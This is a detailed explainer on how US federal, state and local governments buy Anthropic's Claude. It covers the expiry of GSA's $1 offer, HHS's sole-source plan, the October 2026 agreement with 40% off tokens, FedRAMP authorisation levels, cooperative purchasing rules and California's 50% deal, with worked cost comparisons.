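The date was awkward because the federal fiscal year also ends on 30 September. A department that wanted to keep its AI tools would have to pay for them from the next year's budget, and it did not yet know the price.

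### GSA's plans in August

The first public sign of a plan came on 13 August, when Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official in charge of IT products, told an industry event in Virginia that some companies with OneGov deals had "already agreed to extend some limited-time offers" and that others were looking at new ones. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) adds that AI companies were among them. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reported the same plan a day after the event. The Claude offer may have been one of those already extended, since it was originally due to end on 10 August.

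Smeltzer also said GSA was considering "what may not have taken flight so much", which suggests the agency was prepared to let the less popular offers lapse.

Carahsoft, the reseller, gave buyers slightly more information. FedScoop found that Carahsoft's page for Gemini required customers to renew at a per-user price once the promotion ended. According to Carahsoft, ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically, and their price would depend on the number of users. For Claude, Carahsoft gave only the date access would stop. The ChatGPT guidance was soon out of date, because OpenAI's new agreement with GSA in September charged by use.

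In September, GSA credited OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, of which $1.4 billion came from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, according to Will. That is about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the savings against the companies' normal prices, agencies would have needed roughly $1.4 billion more to keep the same tools at those prices, and they would probably have bought much less.

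GSA's case for negotiating as one buyer is strongest before anyone has adopted a product. In August 2026 it could still negotiate for every agency at once, but the companies knew that many agency staff were already using their tools. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor, thought the government had already lost its bargaining power because of the steep discounts.

Letting access lapse also carried risks. FedScoop cited a July Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency dropped a popular chatbot to save money, its staff might paste government data into personal accounts, where the agency has much less control over it.

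### USAi starts charging

An agency with no budget for Claude might have planned to fall back on USAi, a platform GSA launched in August 2025 for experimenting with several companies' models for free. But at the start of September 2026, GSA changed its website to say that agencies would pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs".

The platform fee is for the service itself, and the passthrough costs are what the AI companies charge for the agency's use of their models, which GSA passes on. The free fallback therefore disappeared in the same month the near-free offers were due to end. GSA did not respond when Will asked for specifics about the new pricing.

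On 27 October, the day GSA announced the new Claude agreement, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, explained in a webinar what agencies would get for their money. His main argument was that USAi saves time. A federal agency has to give a system formal security approval, known as an authority to operate, before staff can use it, which can take months. Agencies have then tended to run separate pilots and, in Palmer's account, solve "the same problems over and over". With USAi, GSA handles the purchasing and testing, which Palmer called "the boring work", and an agency's team can start using the models quickly.

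Bracken (2026) notes in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* that Palmer did not directly address the new charges. Palmer did say GSA was still focused on "passing on those OneGov savings" and was moving from small pilots to broader operational use. He was also working on standard designs for agencies and a common way to record how systems are used. These records could help with budgeting, because an agency cannot forecast a usage bill without knowing how much its staff use the models.

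Palmer did not say exactly how the savings reach an agency. In the simplest arrangement, GSA would buy model use at the OneGov price and charge agencies the same amount. A 40% discount on Claude would then cut the usage charge by 40%, but the platform fee would offset part of the saving. Whether USAi is cheaper than a direct order would depend mostly on the size of that fee. A small agency with few security specialists has more to gain from the platform than a large department that has already approved and installed Claude.

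### One more month at $1

On 17 September GSA updated its OneGov page to show that the $1 offer would run until 31 October. OpenAI had announced its new agreement a week earlier, so the Gemini offer was the only one of the three still due to expire at the end of September, as Robles pointed out. Google later extended it too.

The extra month would have cost a department with 60,000 accounts $3.6 million at Anthropic's standard government price. It also ran past the end of the financial year, but was too short for most agencies to hold a competition for a replacement.

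GSA and Anthropic announced the new terms on 27 October. Agencies that had waited for the terms had four days to work out what Claude would cost before the old price ended. Wilkinson wrote that the new OneGov agreements had been "highly anticipated" as agencies dealt with their dependence on promotional prices.

Some federal offices were evidently paying Anthropic on other terms while the $1 offer was open. The State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs gave Anthropic a fixed-price order for $18,960 in February 2026, according to contract data in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

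### HHS plans to buy Claude without a competition

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not wait for the new terms. On 19 October, twelve days before the $1 offer ended, it published a notice on SAM.gov, the government's website for contract opportunities, saying that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one awarded without competition. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) linked the plan to the end of the $1 offer.

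HHS described the purchase as "a limited continuity of services award" that would keep Claude running while the department prepared a competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, does not give the award's value or length, and found it hard to tell from the notice which of the department's existing agreements the award would continue.

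The later competition is for a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement under which a department places orders as needs arise. HHS plans to have several companies supply advanced AI models across the department. In October it was unclear whether the competition had started.

HHS argued that, in the meantime, only Claude could meet its needs: chat, drafting, summarisation, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. It added that Claude is Anthropic's proprietary model family and that the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

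This resembles a standard reason for skipping a competition. HHS's purchasing rules, last reviewed in December 2025, recognise cases where there is "only one responsible source" and no other product will satisfy the agency's requirements.

HHS made two arguments. The first, that only Claude can provide chat, drafting and summarisation, is weak because these are ordinary chatbot functions and HHS had given all its workers ChatGPT a year earlier. The second, that no other company can continue a Claude deployment, is true, but only because HHS defined its requirement as continuing one. An agency could use the same reasoning to avoid competition for almost any software it already has, including ChatGPT.

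Tillipman similarly told Alder that the notice described fairly general chatbot services, which made it a questionable use of sole-sourcing. She read the notice as an apparent admission that HHS depends on Claude. If switching was too painful or expensive, she said, then HHS had negotiated poorly despite all the warnings. She thought HHS's real reason was that a change would "be a pain", which is "not a normal justification". Neither HHS nor Anthropic responded to Alder's questions.

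In HHS's defense, GSA had not yet announced a price for November when HHS published the notice, and without some arrangement staff might have lost access at the end of the month. A short bridging contract followed by an open competition is a reasonable way to deal with that, though how reasonable depends on how short the contract is and whether the competition takes place. But HHS had known for months that the offer was temporary, so it could have started the competition earlier.

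GSA and Anthropic announced the October agreement eight days after the notice. The agreement gave HHS a discounted price and removed much of the urgency, but did not settle the objection about competition, because OneGov buyers must still follow the normal ordering rules. The headline of Alder's second FedScoop article on the case said the award "continues to raise questions". It is not clear whether HHS has since signed the contract or is paying the October price.

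### How dependent HHS was

HHS looks like a clear example of the lock-in that critics of the $1 offer had predicted. Ten months after introducing Claude across the department, it told other suppliers that only Claude would meet its needs.

But HHS had already stopped using Claude once. On 2 March 2026, the Monday after President Trump's order, the department told staff they could no longer log in, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* quotes an instruction to staff to move their work to "one of the department's other approved enterprise AI solutions". HHS's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini.

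Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the court order suspending Trump's ban did not take effect until 2 April, so HHS staff probably went without Claude for at least a month. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only Claude can meet the department's needs. It also means the deployment HHS wanted to continue in October had been interrupted earlier that year.

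The March interruption is good evidence that HHS could switch, but poor evidence that switching was easy enough to give it a strong bargaining position on price. An FDA employee described lost work to NOTUS, and a department carrying out a president's order can tolerate disruption that it would never accept to save money on software.

HHS then went back to Claude, although the injunction did not require it to. Lock-in may explain this, or staff may have thought Claude was better, as the FDA employee did. Either would lead HHS to keep paying for Claude, and the notice offers little evidence for one over the other. An open competition would be more informative, because HHS would have to compare Claude with its rivals on price and performance and say how much switching would cost.

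The news organisation ProPublica describes an earlier case in which free software for federal agencies led to lock-in. Microsoft gave agencies free trials of security upgrades. Once agencies had installed them, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay for the upgraded subscriptions. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft has said its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

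A chatbot is easier to replace than security software built into an organisation's computer systems. The comparison fits better where an agency has built Claude into its own software, because switching to another model then means rewriting and retesting that software. The FDA started such a switch with Elsa, so it is possible, though the cost is unknown.

The critics' main prediction was that dependent agencies would end up paying much more than they would have agreed to at the start. The HHS case is still inconclusive on this. Any normal price would be a huge increase on $1, so an increase alone would not prove the critics right. A better test is to compare what HHS pays for Claude with what a similar customer pays when it can easily choose another vendor.

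## 27 October 2026: the terms of the new agreement

The October agreement takes 40% off the price of the tokens that government buyers use, requires no minimum purchase and runs for 27 months. Federal agencies could order on these terms from the day of the announcement, four days before the $1 offer ended.

The public terms are brief and leave out things a contracting officer would want to know, such as whether Anthropic still charges for each account. GSA keeps fuller terms behind a login. In August 2026, it told buyers that only authenticated government users could open the sheet with the latest details of each OneGov agreement.

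### What the discount covers

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) lists three discounted products: Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. The earlier $1 offer did not include the API. Automated jobs that run through the API can use far more tokens than a person typing questions, so a discount on those jobs could be worth more.

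The new agreement also covers more models. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* limited $1 buyers to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) says that, according to GSA's news release, the new discount applies to all Claude models available to the government. That includes Opus, and it should include models Anthropic releases before 2029, because the description doesn't list models or give a cut-off date.

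The phrase "available to the government" still limits the discount, because an agency cannot use the discount on a model it has no access to. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), published on 30 November, announces access to Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for cyber defence in Amazon's government cloud, but only for verified security teams.

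GSA's listing is narrower than Anthropic's. In late November, GSA's buying page listed only one Claude product, Claude Enterprise, at a "40% discount on tokens until Jan 2029". This is probably shorthand, since the page also lists OpenAI's offer as just ChatGPT Enterprise. But Claude Enterprise is the product still waiting for FedRAMP authorisation, so a buyer who needs Claude for Government should check that the reseller's quote lists it.

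The listing also doesn't specify which price the 40% is taken off. For Everfox, a security company, GSA specified 50% off the commercial list price. Anthropic's published token prices are the obvious baseline for Claude, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's buying page confirms this.

### No minimum, and help with setting up

An agency can start with a few users and stop without owing anything for service it didn't use. Anthropic presented this as a way for agencies with tight budgets and slow purchasing to try Claude on hard problems without a large upfront commitment. The arrangement also fits GSA's standard advice to test a tool with a small group before buying it more widely.

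The agency still has to budget for its staff's usage in advance and monitor the total. Anthropic announced in *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) that administrators could allocate and control spending in the desktop version of Claude for Government. These controls mattered less when a flat fee capped the bill.

Anthropic also promised a dedicated programme to help agencies put Claude to use, based on programmes it runs for private customers. It was due to start within weeks of the announcement. Anthropic did not say what the programme would cost, how much help an agency would get, or whether small agencies would qualify. It had been equally vague about the technical support in the $1 offer.

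### Twenty-seven months

The discount ends on 31 January 2029, according to a GSA website that Nextgov cited and Constantin repeated. A 27-month term ending that day would start on 1 November 2026, the day after the $1 offer expired. On 27 October, Anthropic told agencies they could order at the discount, so the two offers seem to have overlapped for a few days.

This is much more stable than the old arrangement, which GSA announced for a year at most and then extended at short notice. The new term runs 16 months past the minimum that GSA requested from companies in December 2025. It covers nearly all of fiscal year 2027, all of fiscal 2028 and the first four months of fiscal 2029, so an agency preparing its 2029 budget will know its discount for only those four months.

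When a 40% discount ends, the bill for the same use rises by two-thirds. An agency can plan for that increase much more easily than for the jump from $1 to an unknown price.

It is less clear how long the discount lasts for orders placed late in the term. Under the $1 offer, access ended on the same day for every agency, however recently it had signed up. If the new discount works the same way, an agency that orders in August 2028 will get it for about six months. If each order keeps its price for a full year, an agency could save money by ordering just before the deadline.

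### How federal agencies order

Agencies can order through the Schedule now. Anthropic described this as buying "from us directly", but GSA tells agencies on its page to contact a reseller. In its July 2026 guidance for public-sector customers, Anthropic said it took some orders itself and others through Carahsoft.

"Directly" may just mean that the agency buys Anthropic's own product rather than using Claude inside another company's cloud. In that case, a reseller could still handle the paperwork. GSA's instruction is safer to follow, since GSA runs the Schedule.

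The discount will also apply through cloud providers "in the coming months", but Anthropic gave no date. Many agencies already run systems on Amazon's or Google's cloud and can add Claude to their existing account and bill today, but without any assurance of the OneGov price. In July Anthropic was referring customers to Amazon for prices and commitments, and noted that Amazon usually charged by the token.

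A third route is USAi, GSA's own platform, with its separate platform fee.

### Price protection, usage data and seat fees

GSA's agreement with OpenAI gives some idea of what the Claude agreement may contain. GSA announced it less than seven weeks earlier, and it has the same basic structure: 27 months, a percentage off tokens and no minimum. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) collects its terms from GSA's news release and OneGov page. They include several that Anthropic did not mention in its own announcement:

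- "most-favored pricing protections", which usually mean that the buyer gets any better price the seller gives a comparable customer
- a duty to give GSA data on usage and cost savings
- a checkpoint after one year to assess progress
- no platform-access fee
- GSA's AI terms and conditions, meant to help protect government data.

The first three appeared only on GSA's OneGov page, not in its news release about OpenAI, so the fact that Anthropic didn't mention them is weak evidence that the Claude agreement lacks them. GSA called the OpenAI deal the first agreement in the next phase of its AI strategy, which suggests it planned to base later agreements on it. But the two companies negotiated different discounts, so they may have negotiated different protections too.

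**Price protection.** Most-favoured pricing would help buyers if Anthropic offered another large customer 50% off, but not if it raised its list price for everyone. Only a freeze or cap on the list price would protect them against that, and the published terms of both agreements contain neither. GSA described OpenAI's offer as "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing", but only the percentage discount is fixed.

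A most-favoured clause of the usual kind would not oblige Anthropic to lower its price if Google undercut it in 2027. But the agreement sets no minimum spend, so an agency could move its work to Gemini, which puts some pressure on Anthropic's price. That pressure is weaker if switching is hard for the agency.

GSA will want to know how many tokens agencies bought, and at what price, before it negotiates for 2029. Greg Barbaccia, the former federal chief information officer, had expected pricing after the $1 offers to be based on such figures. If Anthropic has no duty to supply them, GSA will have to gather them from resellers and dozens of agencies. A review checkpoint like OpenAI's would come in late 2027, when GSA could raise problems with more than a year of the agreement left.

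In July 2026, Claude for Government cost $60 per seat per month with no extra charge for tokens, so a discount on tokens would not lower its price. Anthropic must therefore have either moved the product to token billing or applied the 40% discount to the seat fee. Its announcement does not specify which, but it describes agencies paying for the usage they consume, which suggests token billing.

Claude Enterprise raises a similar problem, because Anthropic was charging $20 per seat on top of tokens. Constantin writes that agencies "pay only for what they use", which, taken literally, rules out a monthly charge for an idle account. But GSA's listing mentions a discount only on tokens, so agencies might still pay the full seat fee. That fee could be the larger part of the bill for an agency whose staff use Claude lightly, so the question is worth settling before ordering.

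GSA says all OneGov agreements include standard terms on support, security patches and access controls. It has published less about which government uses Anthropic may prohibit, the issue that started the dispute with the Pentagon. The announcement does not mention Anthropic's usage restrictions or GSA's proposed AI clause.

### Which product can hold which data

FedRAMP authorises cloud services, and Anthropic points out in its July guidance that an AI model is a software component rather than a service. The same Claude model can therefore be acceptable for a confidential case file in one product and off limits in another, depending on where the model runs.

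| Way of using Claude | Authorisation in October 2026 | Suited to | 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Staff working with sensitive unclassified data | Now |
| Claude Enterprise | In process for FedRAMP Moderate | Work that does not require FedRAMP authorisation | Now |
| Claude API, direct from Anthropic | None that Anthropic lists | Software that does not require FedRAMP authorisation | Now |
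| Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High; some models also have Pentagon authorisations | An agency's own software | "In the coming months" |
| Google Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | FedRAMP High | An agency's own software | "In the coming months" |

#### Claude for Government

An agency can use this product today for law enforcement records, financial and legal data, and controlled unclassified information (material that is not secret but is restricted by law or policy). Its High authorisation also covers less sensitive work, so an agency could give it to all staff instead of sorting them by the data they handle.

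Anthropic made Claude for Government "generally available" on 30 September 2026. Agencies including HHS had already been using the product for more than a year, and the change mainly concerned the newer desktop version. That version includes Claude Code, which writes and modernises software, and Claude Cowork, which works on files on an employee's computer and can draft memos or review bids. Both had been in public beta, a test open to all customers, since 7 July. In September, FedScoop reported that an Anthropic official named Carlson expected the desktop version to leave beta within weeks.

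Anthropic says the product has "near-feature parity" with its commercial versions, so some features are still missing or unfinished. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* lists two that were only in early access: the command-line version of Claude Code, and Claude for Microsoft 365. An agency whose staff want Claude inside Word or Outlook should check that the feature is ready before relying on it.

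#### Claude Enterprise

Claude Enterprise does not have a FedRAMP authorisation. It is in process for one at the Moderate level through FedRAMP 20x, and Anthropic has not announced when it expects a decision. If the decision comes after 1 January 2027, the new certification classes will apply, and the equivalent of Moderate will probably be Class C.

Being in process satisfies GSA's rule for cloud providers. But the agency's security officials still have to approve the product for a particular system, and they may well refuse if that system handles anything beyond public information.

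Anthropic also has a letter from an outside assessor attesting that Claude Enterprise meets NIST 800-171, a federal security standard, so it tells customers they can use the product for controlled unclassified information. The standard was written for contractors and other organisations outside the federal government, so the letter is more useful to a contractor than to a federal department, which generally needs FedRAMP authorisation for its cloud services.

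In July, Claude Enterprise was the only Anthropic product sold on Amazon's online marketplace, and Anthropic warned that buying it there did not bring it under FedRAMP. The authorisation belongs to Bedrock, a separate Amazon service.

#### Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI

Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are cloud services that let customers run models from several companies. An agency connects its own software to Claude there, and the data stays within a cloud service the agency may already have approved. The service must be configured correctly. Anthropic's guidance refers specifically to AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate region for US government work, and to Assured Workloads, Google's set of controls for regulated data.

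Both have FedRAMP High authorisation. On Bedrock, some Claude models are also authorised at IL4 and IL5, two Pentagon levels for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon can make little use of these authorisations while it excludes Claude, but they have civilian uses. Anthropic accepts technical data covered by arms-export rules only through Bedrock, because of its IL5 status. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, would therefore have to use Bedrock if it wanted Claude to read such data.

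Claude also runs in Amazon's cloud region for data classified up to Secret, and Carlson said in September that Mythos and Opus would come to classified environments. Anthropic discussed only unclassified work when it announced the agreement, so it is unclear whether the 40% discount will apply to classified use.

A federal agency gets 40% off the Claude API if it buys from Anthropic, but the API services on Anthropic's list of FedRAMP security authorisations are Amazon's and Google's, where the discount has not started. Until it does, many agencies that want to build software on Claude have little use for the API discount.

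### One agency, three needs

Suppose a federal agency pays disability benefits. Its press office wants help rewriting leaflets in plain English, its claims examiners want summaries of medical files, and its software team wants to build a tool that reads incoming claims and sends each one to the right office.

The examiners have the simplest choice. The agency rates its claims system High because a leak or a corrupted file could severely harm claimants, so the examiners need Claude for Government, which currently has both the required authorisation and the discount.

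The press office handles only text that the agency is about to publish, so Claude Enterprise would be adequate if the security office approves it. But the agency would then have two products to approve, train people on and monitor. Putting everyone on Claude for Government makes more sense unless Claude Enterprise is much cheaper or has a feature the press office needs.

The software team can write its tool with Claude Code inside Claude for Government, at the discounted price. The finished tool needs an API because it has to send thousands of claims a day to Claude automatically. The claims contain medical details, so the agency would use Bedrock or Vertex AI, probably through whichever cloud it already has. It could launch the tool at once and pay the cloud provider's current price, or test on a small batch of claims and expand when the discount arrives. I would be cautious about sending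 real claims through Anthropic's own API to get the discount sooner, since that would put High data into a service that isn't authorised for it.

### The old and new terms compared

Accounts of the old offer conflict. In its July guidance, Anthropic called it "$1/month" and limited it to Claude for Government, while GSA and Carahsoft also included Claude Enterprise and did not describe the dollar as monthly. The table gives GSA's and Carahsoft's version.

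| | The $1 offer | The October agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 12 August 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| Price | $1 per agency at first; GSA's 2026 listing has $1 per user | 40% off tokens |
| Minimum purchase | The $1 fee | None |
| End date | 10 August 2026, later extended to 31 October 2026 | 31 January 2029 |
| Products | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government, Claude API |
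| Models | Haiku and Sonnet base models | All Claude models available to the government |
| Eligible buyers | Federal agencies, Congress and the courts | All federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies |
| Ordering | Carahsoft's Schedule contract; Congress and the courts through their own contracts | The Schedule now; cloud providers "in the coming months" |
| Help for agencies | Technical support, amount unspecified | Implementation programme, details unspecified |
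| Separate seat fee | None announced | Not specified |
| Protection if list prices rise | Not specified | Not specified |

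## What the agreement offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments

The October agreement opens the 40% discount to states, cities, counties, school districts, tribes and territories. The $1 offer excluded all of them. In August 2026 GSA marked that offer "Federal Agencies Only", and only three of the 23 OneGov discounts it listed at the time named buyers outside the federal government.

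FedScoop reported that state and local governments gained access to Claude through the Schedule in August 2025, so the October 2026 agreement gives them a discount on a product they could already order.

### How a federal price reaches a city

Section 502(c) of title 40 of the US Code lets cities buy through some of GSA's contracts, which is called cooperative purchasing. According to GSA's *Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts by Eligible Non-Federal Entities*, it covers only two categories of the Schedule: information technology, which includes software, and security and protection.

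GSA's *Eligible SINs for cooperative purchasing* breaks these categories down further. It includes software licences and cloud computing, and a product like Claude would normally fall under one or the other. It also includes IT training and professional services, so a county could hire help setting Claude up.

Some buyers qualify under other laws:

| Buyer | Legal route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
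| States, cities, counties, school districts, public colleges and universities | Cooperative purchasing | IT and security categories only |
| Tribal governments | Cooperative purchasing | IT and security categories only |
| Tribes that run federal programmes themselves under a self-determination agreement | Separate laws on tribal self-determination | The agreement must be active, and the purchase must help carry it out |
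| Tribally controlled schools | A separate law on tribal schools | The school must have an active federal grant |
| American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands | Section 1469e of title 48, according to the consultancy page Federal Schedules' *Who Can You Sell To Using Your GSA Schedule Contract?* | The territory's own purchasing rules |

State legislatures, courts and regional councils of governments also qualify, according to a 2007 GSA guide. Contractors and grantees do not qualify, so a company that runs a city's call centre cannot order Claude at the city's price. A city needs specific permission to resell what it buys.

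The Congressional Research Service's *GSA's Federal Supply Schedule* describes three other programmes that let states and localities use the Schedule. They are for disasters, public health emergencies and equipment for purposes such as homeland security, so an ordinary order for Claude would go through cooperative purchasing.

State, local, tribal and territorial governments can choose whether to use the Schedule, and the company holding the contract can decline their orders, although GSA encourages it to accept them. For example, a reseller might turn down a village that wants three accounts or a state that insists on unusual contract terms.

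GSA also keeps the right to restrict outside use of the Schedule, for example after a change in its terms. If GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule again, as it did in February 2026, states would lose this way of buying Claude, even though President Trump's order never applied to them.

### Placing an order

Suppose a county planning office wants Claude to summarise applications and draft letters. The order would go roughly as follows.

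1. **Check the county's own law.** Federal law allows the purchase, but the county's purchasing officer also needs authority under state and local rules. The State of Oregon, for example, tells its agencies to try the state's own priority sources first. An agency that finds nothing suitable must then establish that it has the legal authority to use the federal programme, that the product meets all state requirements, and that the purchase is in its best interest.
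2. **Find an eligible contract.** GSA marks eligible items with a "COOP" icon in its online catalogues. For Claude, GSA tells buyers to contact a reseller.
3. **Get quotes.** The county can ask for them through eBuy, GSA's online tool for requesting quotations, which GSA's *eBuy Buyer jobaid* describes as open to state and local agencies. An archived version of GSA's *Cooperative Purchasing* recommends the federal ordering procedures without requiring them, and tells buyers to follow their local rules on competition. If those rules demand three bids, the GSA price does not remove the need for them.
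4. **Review security and privacy.** FedRAMP covers federal data, so the county has to decide for itself whether a product is safe enough for its residents' data. It can treat a FedRAMP authorisation as useful evidence.
5. **Settle the terms.** The Schedule's terms carry over to the order with some exceptions, according to GSA, and the buyer can add others that do not conflict with them. The county might add a deadline for reporting data breaches.
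6. **Order and pay.** The county issues its own order and pays from its own budget.

GSA's work mainly saves the county from negotiating a price and a contract from scratch. A large state with its own technology purchasing office may not need that help, and California had already negotiated for itself.

### California's half-price agreement

On 29 June 2026, four months before the GSA announcement, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California's state agencies could buy Claude at a discount. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (California Governor's Office, 2026) gives the discount as 50% "per seat". Cities and counties get the same offer. Anthropic also agreed to provide free staff training, technical assistance, and advice from its developers on how to fit Claude into existing work.

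California's agreement, like GSA's, sets a price and leaves each department to decide whether to buy. Claude was the first AI productivity tool that California offered statewide through its new shared contracts, known as SITeS. By November 2026, the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange* listed six suppliers of general AI tools, with a warning that a listing is not approval to buy.

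Several parts of the state government were using Claude before the deal. Officials had used it to help run Engaged California, a platform for public consultation, and to develop Poppy, an AI assistant for state workers. The Department of Motor Vehicles was using it to reduce waiting times, and the health department was using it to help administer Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The technology department and the emergency services office were using it to find and fix flaws in the state's software.

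This existing use was one of the state's reasons for negotiating. Chris Given, California's chief information officer, expected many departments to "switch their usage to this contract", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026), which cites an interview with Politico. Given said that when the state sees use of a tool rising, it wants the best price. In the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), Tiffany Angulo, the official in charge of statewide technology purchasing, gave as a second reason that one central agreement spares departments a long procurement.

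#### Ordering under the California contract

The SITeS contracts are for general office work that the state considers low-risk, such as drafting, summarising and translating. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out the procedure. Every buyer fills in the same order form, but the review beforehand depends on the buyer and the intended use.

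A department under the governor must complete a risk assessment first. If the use is low-risk, the department keeps the assessment on file and goes ahead. If the risk is moderate or high, it must send the assessment to the technology department and wait for recommendations. A high-risk use also requires a consultation. The state encourages, but does not require, local governments to do their own assessments. A city can therefore buy faster than a state department, but its plan gets less outside review.

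#### Buying from a company the Pentagon called a risk

California made its half-price deal with Anthropic while the Pentagon was excluding the company as a supply chain risk. Constantin (2026) contrasted the deal with federal policy in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*. The state's announcements did not mention the supply chain risk designation.

Newsom had prepared for such a disagreement by signing an executive order on AI purchasing on 30 March, four days after Judge Lin suspended the federal ban on Claude. California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) explains that the order lets California separate its authorisation of suppliers from the federal government's if necessary. The governor's office also accused the Trump administration of trying to make companies violate their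 users' privacy and civil rights. The accusation did not name Anthropic, but it fits the company's account of its dispute with the Pentagon.

Ground News' *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules*, a summary of press reports, adds that the order requires the state to review federal supply chain risk designations before it contracts with AI companies. Neither of the state's announcements about Claude mentions a review, so it is unclear whether officials examined the Pentagon's reasons and rejected them or considered them irrelevant to office work.

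The Pentagon's concerns were arguably irrelevant to California, because they were about military operations, and a state office such as a motor vehicle department can cope with a chatbot that refuses a request. But Newsom, a Democrat, had political reasons to side with a Californian company against the Trump administration, and the March announcement is full of criticism of that administration. The stated reasons of price and convenience are still plausible, because departments were already using Claude.

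The designation could still limit how some state bodies use Claude. California counts its public universities as state entities, and a university that does research for the Navy would be barred from using Claude for that work, like any other defence contractor.

### 50% off seats or 40% off tokens

California's 50% discount may not be a better deal than GSA's 40%, because the two may apply to different parts of the bill. The governor's office described California's discount as per seat, while GSA lists a discount on tokens. The California Department of Technology described the state's discount only as 50% off Claude, which could mean the whole bill.

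Anthropic usually charges $20 per seat a month for Claude Enterprise, plus the cost of tokens. The table gives the monthly bill for an office of 100 people. Light users each consume $10 of tokens a month at list price, and heavy users $60.

| Terms | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| California, if the discount covers only the seat fee | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| California, if it covers the whole bill | $1,500 | $4,000 |
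| GSA, if buyers still pay the full seat fee | $2,600 | $5,600 |
| GSA, if there is no seat fee | $600 | $3,600 |

If California discounts only seats and GSA discounts only tokens, the two offers cost the same at $25 of tokens per person a month. California's offer is cheaper below that level, and GSA's is cheaper above it. If GSA buyers pay no seat fee, GSA's offer is the cheapest in both columns.

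In July, Anthropic charged $60 a month for a Claude for Government seat that included usage up to a limit. If California's contract offers such seats at half price, the office would pay $3,000 a month for any amount of use within the limit, well below all the other figures for heavy use.

A Californian buyer would probably choose the state contract for ordinary office staff, even if it cost slightly more. The purchasing procedure is already in place, the training is free, and the buyer does not depend on GSA keeping Anthropic on the Schedule. A department that buys directly from a vendor or reseller must follow all the state's regular AI purchasing rules, according to the California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert*.

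GSA's offer suits software teams better than California's contract, which is for office productivity, because the GSA discount includes the Claude API. GSA's discount also has an end date, January 2029, while California did not announce one.

Anyone choosing between the two should ask both suppliers to price the same expected use, and may also want to ask whether the discounts can be combined, though neither government has suggested that they can.

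### Other purchases, and the response since October

By early December 2026, there were no reports of any state, local, tribal or territorial government ordering Claude under the October agreement. Anthropic named no such buyer when it announced the deal, and neither did Wilkinson or Constantin in their coverage. No reaction from state technology officials or their associations had been reported either.

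This is weak evidence that governments are uninterested. Public bodies rarely complete a technology purchase in five weeks, and a small city's order would not make the news. Many local governments will also have set their budgets before the discount was available.

Some had already bought Claude or were using it on other terms:

- **Maryland** announced a deal in 2025 under which state employees would use Claude in work on child poverty, housing and public services, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price*.
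- **The University of Texas at Dallas** offers its departments Claude for Education at $216 per user a year for a standard seat and $600 for a premium one, according to UT Dallas' *Enterprise AI Tools*.
- **Utah** tested Claude Code with developers in ten state agencies.

Universities qualify to buy through the Schedule, but Claude for Education is not one of the three products that Anthropic listed for the October agreement. A standard seat in the Texas example costs the equivalent of $18 a month, so a university would need to compare prices before switching to Claude Enterprise for the discount.

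In June 2026 Anthropic also started a $15 million cyber defence programme that offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments free credits for using Claude and help finding security flaws. California and Texas joined first, and Anthropic later reported that more than half of the states had taken part. These states have tried Claude but may not have bought it. Once their credits run out, they will have to decide whether to pay for it, like federal agencies on the $1 offer.

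### What a small government gains

The agreement is probably most useful to a small government outside California that has no state contract. It gives a town a 40% discount that its clerk would have little chance of negotiating with a company of Anthropic's size. The town can also start with two or three people, because there is no minimum purchase. OpenAI's September agreement is also open to states and localities, so the clerk can compare two discounted products.

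The savings may be modest for a small government. If a town has twelve employees who each use $30 of tokens a month at list price, the discount saves it $144 a month, or $1,728 a year. A few days of a lawyer's time to review the contract could cost that much. A state that runs millions of documents through the API could save much more.

Unpredictable token bills could be a particular problem for a town, whose council typically approves a budget once a year. One employee who runs the whole planning archive through Claude could use several months' allowance in a week. Someone at the town has to set the usage limits that GSA recommends and read the reports. California's per-seat price may therefore suit a small city better, if it includes usage.

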